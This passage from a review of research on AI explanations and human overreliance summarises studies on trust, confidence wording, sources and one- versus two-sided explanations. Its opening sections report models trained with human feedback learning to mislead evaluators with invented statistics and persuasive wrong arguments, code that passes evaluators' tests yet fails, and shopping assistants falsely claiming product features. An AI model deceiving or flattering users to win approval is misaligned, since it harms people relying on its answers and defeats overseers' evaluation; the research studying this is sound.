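Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers trained small models with three different rewards. For the passage task, they used one reward model trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

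People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each passage question. They could consult the passage, but it was usually far too long to read properly in that time. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Rise in approval |
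|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Overreliance rose by 18 to 24 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, readers made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

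The training made people more willing to approve outputs and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, the figures for mistakes and approval would imply that people accepted about 11 more wrong outputs and 5 fewer right ones per 100 in the first row. For programs, they accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones.

The models already invented evidence before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and what they invented afterwards was more persuasive. One evaluator's comment on an argument about academic publishing began "Agree!" and cited the argument's made-up statistics. Earlier arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which readers noticed, while later ones kept to the same side. One faulty program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's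 own tests. Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs from after the training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy rose, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. But their arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, and readers often chose "not sure". A model can learn to answer correctly without learning to explain its answers in a way that helps readers recognise they are right.

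### How much the training setup matters

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the passage experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The reward models were never given the passage. The model in training received only a shortened version, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not identify one. In the formula above, *a* and *b* were practically equal, so training could improve only the arguments.

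They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They argue that human raters have no time to check long documents and that many companies lack the computing power to train on full texts. The first point has some merit. GopherCite's reward model also worked without the full document, although it did receive a genuine quotation.

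Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. It is now doubtful that ordinary RLHF would produce such models when they can read the material they are arguing about. The evidence from the programs is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and they write that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions rather than hired annotators' ratings.

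Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar problem when the model did have the facts. They trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. When the assistants were rewarded for the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose, but the average value of the purchases fell below zero, the score for buying nothing. One assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

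The researchers showed raters a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs, before asking for a rating. The value of the purchases then rose along with satisfaction. In the medicine example, a rater would find out whether the dose was safe before scoring the answer. Language models played the customers and raters in training, but the researchers report that their method also improved outcomes and satisfaction in a study with human users.

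*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the assistants trained on immediate satisfaction wrote. When the table didn't specify the feature a customer wanted, one model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. Literally true but misleading statements became 57.8% more frequent, and unverified claims 55.6% more frequent. On two broader sets of questions, the increases were only about 4% to 9%, so most of the change was specific to shopping. The researchers also estimated what the models "believed" from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options, and concluded that the training had mainly changed what the models claimed, not how well they could tell what was true.

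*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines a related problem, models that agree uncritically with their users. It identifies conditions under which preference data skews the reward and therefore the model's behaviour, and studies a mitigation.

### Comparing responses or seeing one alone

RLHF usually relies on comparisons between responses, but a person using an AI assistant normally sees one response at a time. Sharma, Siu and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference in *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024). They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI. The responses came in 11 styles. Some explained the headline before giving it, some explained it afterwards, some gave a deliberately false explanation, and some gave none.

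When participants rated the responses one at a time, style had no detectable effect on their trust (*p* = 0.60). The average rating was close to 4 out of 5, even for false explanations. When the same people then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they showed clear preferences. They ranked responses with an explanation above one with only a claim of careful thought, and they ranked false explanations below sincere ones. Similarly, the celebrity photographs made a difference only when people saw claims both with and without them.

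The study can't show whether explanations increase trust in wrong answers, because a headline has no right answer. The high individual ratings may have hidden small differences. Some participants also complained about the claim to have thought "long and deeply", so the explained responses may have won partly because people disliked that phrase.

If the pattern holds for factual questions, a reward model trained on comparisons could learn to favour explanations much more strongly than users would when they see a single response. The assistant would then explain all its answers, including the wrong ones. But switching to individual ratings would also have a drawback, because Sharma and colleagues' participants marked down false explanations only when they could compare them with others.

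### Raters and ordinary users

Giving raters separate scales does not ensure that they make separate judgements. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics from the research team scored answers from four chatbots on criteria such as correctness, depth and credibility. They often confused correctness with depth, and they tended to credit answers for having more references. Users also prefer answers with more references in live comparisons of AI search tools.

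One question was about the April 2025 blackout in Portugal and Spain. DeepSeek's answer scored close to 5 out of 5 on average, although 48 of its source links were missing. One evaluator noticed that some references were missing but considered the two available ones credible. This is only anecdotal evidence, because there were just three evaluators, they had no version with working links for comparison, and there was no agreed explanation of the blackout yet to check the answer against.

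Raters may be harder to fool than ordinary users. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' own preferences at least 85% of the time. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and dropped 10 during training, particularly people who blindly agreed with the model. Raters also have to look at the evidence, while a parent in a hurry may never open the link to the guideline.

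Users have the advantage over raters in other ways. They often ask about things they know, they can check other sources, and they are affected by the result. A parent can phone a pharmacist, whereas Wen and colleagues stopped their student evaluators from copying a program out of the evaluation window so that they couldn't ask ChatGPT about it.

Ratings of support and truth can show when the two diverge and which kinds of evidence people approve of when asked to judge it, but not what the parent would have done if the assistant had given the dose without the quotation.

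## Experiments that compare answers with and without an explanation

An answer influences people even when it comes without a reason, a quotation or a link. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that measured this influence in 3,132 participants. Everyone answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's animated film *Momo*, and could write "I don't know" or leave the box empty. About half could also get answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong and told the model to answer briefly, so participants saw little more than the answer.

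In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, participants without the AI got 28% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and declined 32%. Those with the AI got 11% right and 87% wrong, and declined 2%. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them to answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right. Where participants were asked about their confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

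Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Under these incentives, those with the AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% and got 16% right instead of 11%. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI and nothing for anyone who declined all six. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines. With no money at stake, this reduced the share of declined questions from 35% to 1%.

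Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found AI assistants reliable elsewhere has some reason to prefer their answer to no answer, and the stronger models that the researchers checked, such as GPT-5.5, often got most of these film questions right. The experiments don't settle whether people were foolish to follow the AI. They do show that a wrong answer can persuade most people even when almost nothing accompanies it, which leaves limited room for an explanation to make things worse.

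### The same answers with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues tested what an explanation adds to an AI answer. They gave 308 adults in the United States factual questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" Each question came with a reply from "Theta", an invented AI system. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations (a 2 × 2 × 2 design) once, each on a different question. Participants got no feedback during the experiment on which answers were right.

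The researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so each explanation argued for an answer that had already been chosen. They then compared each answer with its explanation to the same answer with the explanation deleted. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real and relevant to the question.

Participants chose their own final answer and rated, from 1 to 7, both their confidence in it and the reply's justification. The table gives the averages. The last column is calculated from the two acceptance columns using the formula for d′.

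| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Justification, right / wrong | Confidence, right / wrong | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 | 4.55 / 4.92 | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 | 5.26 / 5.47 | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 | 5.50 / 5.43 | 0.15 |
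| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 | 5.83 / 5.61 | 0.10 |

Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8% and of right ones from 67.2% to 78.2%. The rise for right answers is well established (*p* = 0.002), but the rise for wrong answers is less certain, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 11 percentage points if the 308 responses in each condition are treated as independent. When sources were also present, an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, with an interval entirely above zero.

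For wrong answers, justification ratings rose from 2.81 to 5.51, or about 1.4 standard deviations, while acceptance rose by only about 0.12. Some of this gap is almost a matter of definition, since a one-sentence reply contains no justification to rate. Acceptance also started high and had little room to grow. Even so, anyone predicting acceptance from the justification ratings would expect a far larger increase.

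Explanations for right and wrong answers received almost the same rating, 5.52 and 5.51. In terms of the probability argument, *a* and *b* were about equal, so a convincing explanation did not indicate that the answer was right.

Participants were also not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw an explanation. Their d′, which measures this ability, was −0.33 for answers without an explanation and −0.17 for answers with one, a difference small enough to be chance. The negative value without an explanation means that participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Their general readiness to accept answers, measured by *c*, changed more, from −0.61 to −0.86.

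Despite this, explanations slightly improved participants' overall score, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the score would rise from about 63% to 72%. Whether the higher score is worth accepting more wrong answers depends on the stakes.

Some participants treated a missing explanation as a warning. In their comments, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". The result may not carry over to real products, because every participant saw replies both with and without explanations. The effect of the celebrity photographs depended on the same kind of contrast. When a chatbot explains everything, users have no unexplained answers to distrust, so adding or removing explanations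 could have a different effect.

### Sources, clicks and contradictions

Sources had a different effect from explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10, from 78.2% to 68.2%. Justification ratings also began to differ somewhat with correctness, averaging 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

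Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. Based on the figures in the table, people score better with sources alone when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they score better with both, because the explanation persuades them to accept more right answers than wrong ones. Judging by their ratings, participants preferred having both.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened links in all four tasks that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. People who had opened a source still accepted the wrong answer almost two-thirds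 of the time, which is rather high given that the sources were mostly accurate.

Links may also affect people who don't open them. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag". Trusting an answer because it had sources did little harm in this experiment because the sources were good, but the guideline in the medicine example would have looked just as reassuring.

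Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The wrong reply about Brazil began by saying yes, more than two thirds of South Americans live there, and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. For wrong answers without any explanation, the figure was about 73%. (All three figures combine replies with and without sources.)

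So contradictions did make some people less willing to accept the wrong answers, and the consistent explanations did more harm than the overall average suggests. But people rated contradictory explanations only slightly lower for justification, at 5.13 out of 7 against 5.59 for consistent ones. The comparison of acceptance also has a weakness, because the contradictions arose by themselves on three questions, and people may have doubted those three wrong answers more anyway.

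Other features of the design make the percentages harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues used only hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question had two options, so most people would have picked the wrong answer without help, and the 78.2% who accepted it from Theta include many who were not following Theta at all. This is also why wrong answers seemed more plausible than right ones from the start. Theta's accuracy of 50% was also artificially low, and participants could not talk to it.

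In a small study by the same team, 16 participants used ChatGPT freely to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of them. The researchers then suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Final answers changed in 3 of 47 cases, but participants' confidence rose in 19. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

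### Length and expressed confidence

That participant's rule is common but mistaken. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested it by comparing people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which tracks fairly well how often that answer is right, but users don't normally see it. The study recorded this probability for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions. For a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions, it used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Then 301 people read the answers with various explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

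The researchers checked two things. The first was calibration, or whether stated confidence matches accuracy. If someone gives 90% to each of ten answers and six of them are right, that person is off by 30 points. Sorting all the answers into groups by stated confidence and averaging these differences gives the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\bigr|,$$

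where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. People's error was much larger than the models', a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions it arose mainly because people thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants who expected a typical performance from a chatbot would have guessed too high.

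The other measure, the discrimination gap, is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. It compares the models and their readers on AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people reading the standard explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that is a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for their readers. The models' confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it did not reach the people reading the explanations.

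A further experiment also compared answers with and without reasons. It used long explanations (typically between 64 and 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and none at all. It also varied the confidence expressed. Explanations began with a phrase like "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and replies without an explanation contained only the answer and this phrase.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The psychological account predicted this effect of length. Long explanations did not appear to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC for this discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

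"I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence and "I am sure" raised it, whichever model had produced the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. Rather than test new participants, they reanalysed their existing data, keeping only the judgements in which a hesitant phrase had happened to accompany an answer with low model confidence, a moderately confident phrase one with medium confidence, and so on. Both gaps were smaller in this subset.

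However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer in 82% of cases, and when they chose another, they were right only 33% of the time. The warning "I am not sure" is more useful to a parent who can call a pharmacist than it was to participants, who had no one to call.

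How much an assistant could help users by matching its wording to its confidence depends on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These experiments used old models, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar AUC range, about 0.70 to 0.85, for more recent methods and models on realistic factual questions. With an AUC in that range, a model might have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. An assistant that expressed its doubts honestly would therefore express doubt about many correct answers.

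### When behaviour changes and trust ratings do not

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ratings changed a great deal but behaviour changed only a little. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. In their experiment, 218 people judged how well six job applicants fitted a position in insurance and finance. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

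Half of the participants also saw a bar chart explaining the score. It showed how much five features, including final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well, so the chart might show a large penalty for grades that were above average on the CV. The researchers expected people to notice such mismatches and distrust the score.

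Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low scores, moving on average about 27 points away from an inaccurate score and 15 points away from an accurate one. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not (*p* = 0.006), while the charts made no clear difference to how people used accurate scores. Ratings of trust in the algorithm were almost the same with and without the charts, although people who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better. If Hunsicker and colleagues had asked only about trust, they would have missed the charts' effect on how people used inaccurate scores.

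Participants set their ratings on a slider from 0 to 100, so the experiment could detect partial influence that a choice between accepting and rejecting the score would hide. An employer who raises an applicant's score by 20 points when it should rise by 40 has rejected the algorithm's score but is still treating the applicant unfairly. Each participant saw charts with every score or with none, and the charts still had an effect, which helps address the problem of contrast in Kim and colleagues' design.

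The researchers had not predicted this effect and found it in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. They suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may have been convincing. People may also have read the charts and taken the negative bars as evidence against the applicant. A group shown meaningless charts would have helped separate these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one.

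### When people can judge the reasons

Studies had already found before today's chatbots that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) cite a well-known example from 2021, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues, alongside other studies in which explanations helped people reject errors. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues suspected that the difficulty of the decision might explain some of the disagreement between these studies.

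Two hundred participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system also made a prediction, and about half of the participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its prediction. The researchers analysed 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without AI help.

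On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder (*p* = 0.039 for the change) and disappeared for the hardest ones, where the highlights may even have increased overreliance, though the evidence for this is weak. Zhang and colleagues think that people need some idea of the right answer before they can use an explanation to check the AI's answer. Someone who already suspects that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI relied on the wrong words, but someone with no idea of the occupation can't tell whether the highlighted words are the right ones.

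This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most in the largest mazes, but the tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work but has a definite solution. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more work won't show which is correct. Questions about medicine can be hard in both ways.

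The form of the explanation also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles (grids of shapes with one panel missing) and on verbal reasoning, and got quite different results. In the first of three studies, 27 students solved a puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer at each step.

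Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. On puzzles where the AI was wrong and a student had at first disagreed with it, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When students first saw a conflicting answer from the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those most confident switched 36% of the time.

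The second study gave 100 students ten puzzles each. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those with an AI, which was right on six of the ten, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Their scores did not differ significantly by whether they saw the AI's answer alone, a written explanation, a heat map of the important areas or the probability of each option. Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, meaning how often a student rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. It was lowest with written explanations (16.2%) and highest with probabilities (37.5%).

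The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and each group had only 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so this is weak evidence of what may be a serious drawback of explanations. An earlier version of the paper used the phrase "persuasion paradox", but the August 2026 revision drops it and describes the comparison more cautiously.

In the third study, another 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

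| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations gave the best results in every column, and only the students who saw them did better than the AI's 60%. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of written explanations helping people with both right and wrong answers. Better results on wrong answers don't necessarily mean less overreliance, because students who saw the answer alone may have rejected many wrong answers and then picked another wrong option. The explanations may have helped mainly by showing students how to work through the argument.

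Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in words suits a problem in words. A student can check a claim about an LSAT argument against the text, but has to turn a sentence about rotating triangles back into a picture before checking it. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easy. But the studies also used different models to write the explanations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, so better explanations could account for the difference just as well.

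The LSAT result also needs repeating with a larger and more varied group, because it comes from 20 science and engineering students per condition. Even with the AI's explanations, the students corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

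## Experiments that change what the explanation says

Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation that users now see. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the Indian entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problems themselves.

Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the question and the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the fact, either two-sided or one-sided (arguing that the answer was correct, whether or not it was). Each person saw only one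 kind of material, so nobody could treat a missing explanation as a warning, as some participants in Kim and colleagues' study did.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Discrimination (d′) | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
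| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

The d′ column is calculated from the two acceptance columns. Participants accepted wrong answers most often with one-sided explanations and least often with two-sided ones. They also rated one-sided explanations helpful most often.

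### False trust with and without explanations

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation, but in their own table the false trust rate was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. They concede this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

Two other claims have the same problem. All four kinds of explanation brought false trust below the level without explanations, but the researchers say only two-sided explanations did. They also say only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although d′, which measures that ability, was just as high with reasoning traces. The share of correct judgements was also as high (60.5% with reasoning traces and 60.4% with two-sided explanations).

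Overreliance was higher with one-sided explanations, at 58.0% (58 of 100 wrong answers) compared with 54.2% (52 of 96). False trust still fell because participants accepted many more right answers, as with material B in the invented table near the start. The rise in overreliance is uncertain. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 18 percentage points, while the interval for the rise in accepting right answers runs from about 1 to 27 points. There is therefore better evidence that one-sided explanations made people accept more right answers than that they made them accept more wrong ones.

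Palod and colleagues do report significance tests, but every test compares another condition with two-sided explanations. None compares a one-sided explanation with no explanation, which is what their main claim needs. Two of the 12 tests on participants' judgements gave significant results:

- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.017).
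- The odds of judging an answer correctly were 28% lower with no explanation than with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.032).

With 12 tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.004, and neither result meets that threshold. The comparison that matters most for overreliance is between two-sided explanations and no explanation, and that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.156).

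The results also varied with whether participants said, before seeing each answer, that they could solve the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, two-sided explanations led to the most correct judgements (64.0%, against 47.4% for the answer alone). Among those who said they couldn't solve it, reasoning traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations (58.9% and 56.7%), and the answer alone did worst (46.7%). These subgroups are even smaller, so the rankings within them are unreliable.

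### The same results with a more accurate AI

These false trust rates come from an AI that is wrong half the time. To adjust them for a more accurate one, let *p* be the share of AI answers that are right, and let *H* and *F* again be the shares of right and wrong answers that users accept. Then

$$\text{false trust rate}=\frac{(1-p)F}{pH+(1-p)F}.$$

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. The false trust rate would then be about 4.5% with no explanation, 4.0% with one-sided explanations and 3.5% with two-sided ones. The order is the same at any level of accuracy, because it depends only on the ratio of *F* to *H*, but the differences are small when the AI is this accurate.

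The drawback of two-sided explanations is larger with this more accurate AI. Out of 1,000 answers, people would accept about 29 wrong ones with one-sided explanations and 23 with two-sided ones, but they would also reject about 60 more right answers with the two-sided version. Two-sided explanations are therefore better only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Accepting a dangerous dose for a six-year-old probably meets that condition, since a parent who rejects a right answer may only have to call the pharmacist. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers, both right and wrong, from an AI they knew to be this accurate.

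### What a rating of "helpful" meant

Participants said that 83.0% of one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of reasoning traces. Yet R1 produced the traces itself, while V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without any record of R1's work. Participants seem to have rated how well they could follow the text.

The ratings were also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Palod and colleagues don't report them separately for right and wrong answers, but the counts can be worked out from their percentages. Participants found one-sided explanations helpful for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. The figures were 66% and 62% for summaries, 76% and 69% for two-sided explanations, and 62% and 51% for traces. If "helpful" is a fair stand-in for "convincing", *a* and *b* were almost equal for one-sided explanations, the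 kind participants rated helpful most often.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they rated the reasoning trace helpful (55.8% correct) than when they rated it unhelpful (66.7%). The recovered counts show that when they found a trace helpful, they accepted most answers, whether right (89%) or wrong (84%). When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of right answers and only 22% of wrong ones.

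Palod and colleagues conclude that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing, but their other results don't fit this. With one-sided explanations, participants judged 59.6% of answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful and 50.0% when they didn't. With two-sided explanations, the figures were 64.0% and 50.9%. The difference for traces could be due to chance, since it comes from 200 judgements by 25 people. The order of the questions also matters, because participants rated helpfulness last, and someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong had an obvious reason to call the trace unhelpful.

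### What two-sided explanations cost

An older experiment shows the drawback of two-sided explanations more clearly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and other people had written them to be hard to judge. A 2023 version of ChatGPT used ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim to write a short explanation of why the claim was true or false. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. For the two-sided version, ChatGPT used the same paragraphs to argue that the claim was true and, separately, that it was false.

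The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly when ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements where ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
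| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

Two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy by 21 points on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong (*p* = 0.009) but lowered it by 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT got right (*p* = 0.008). Since ChatGPT was right about 78 claims in 100, two-sided explanations would lose about 11 correct judgements per 100 claims and gain fewer than 5. On these figures, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. They were also no better than giving people the Wikipedia paragraphs, although reading the paragraphs took about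 two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

Part of this loss may come from the design, because people who saw the two-sided version did not see ChatGPT's own verdict, which was right 78% of the time. Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen, and people accepted right answers only about 6 points less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but a product could easily show its answer along with the arguments on both sides.

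In Si and colleagues' study, participants' comments suggest how they chose between the sides. In 41.8% of cases they compared the strength of the arguments. One person wrote that the supporting side "seems like it's trying too hard". In another 26.9%, both sides supported the same verdict because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one.

Both clues depend on the AI being bad at defending false claims, but ChatGPT sometimes defended them well. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The supporting explanation gave his rank as third and the opposing one gave it as fifth, and some participants believed the wrong one. If a model could argue equally well for any claim, readers couldn't tell from the two explanations which one was right.

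The opposing argument can also be too general to help. The possible mistakes that V3 listed for the integral problem would apply to almost any calculation. A useful objection to the medicine answer would be specific, such as that the guideline covers only adults.

### Explanations written to mislead

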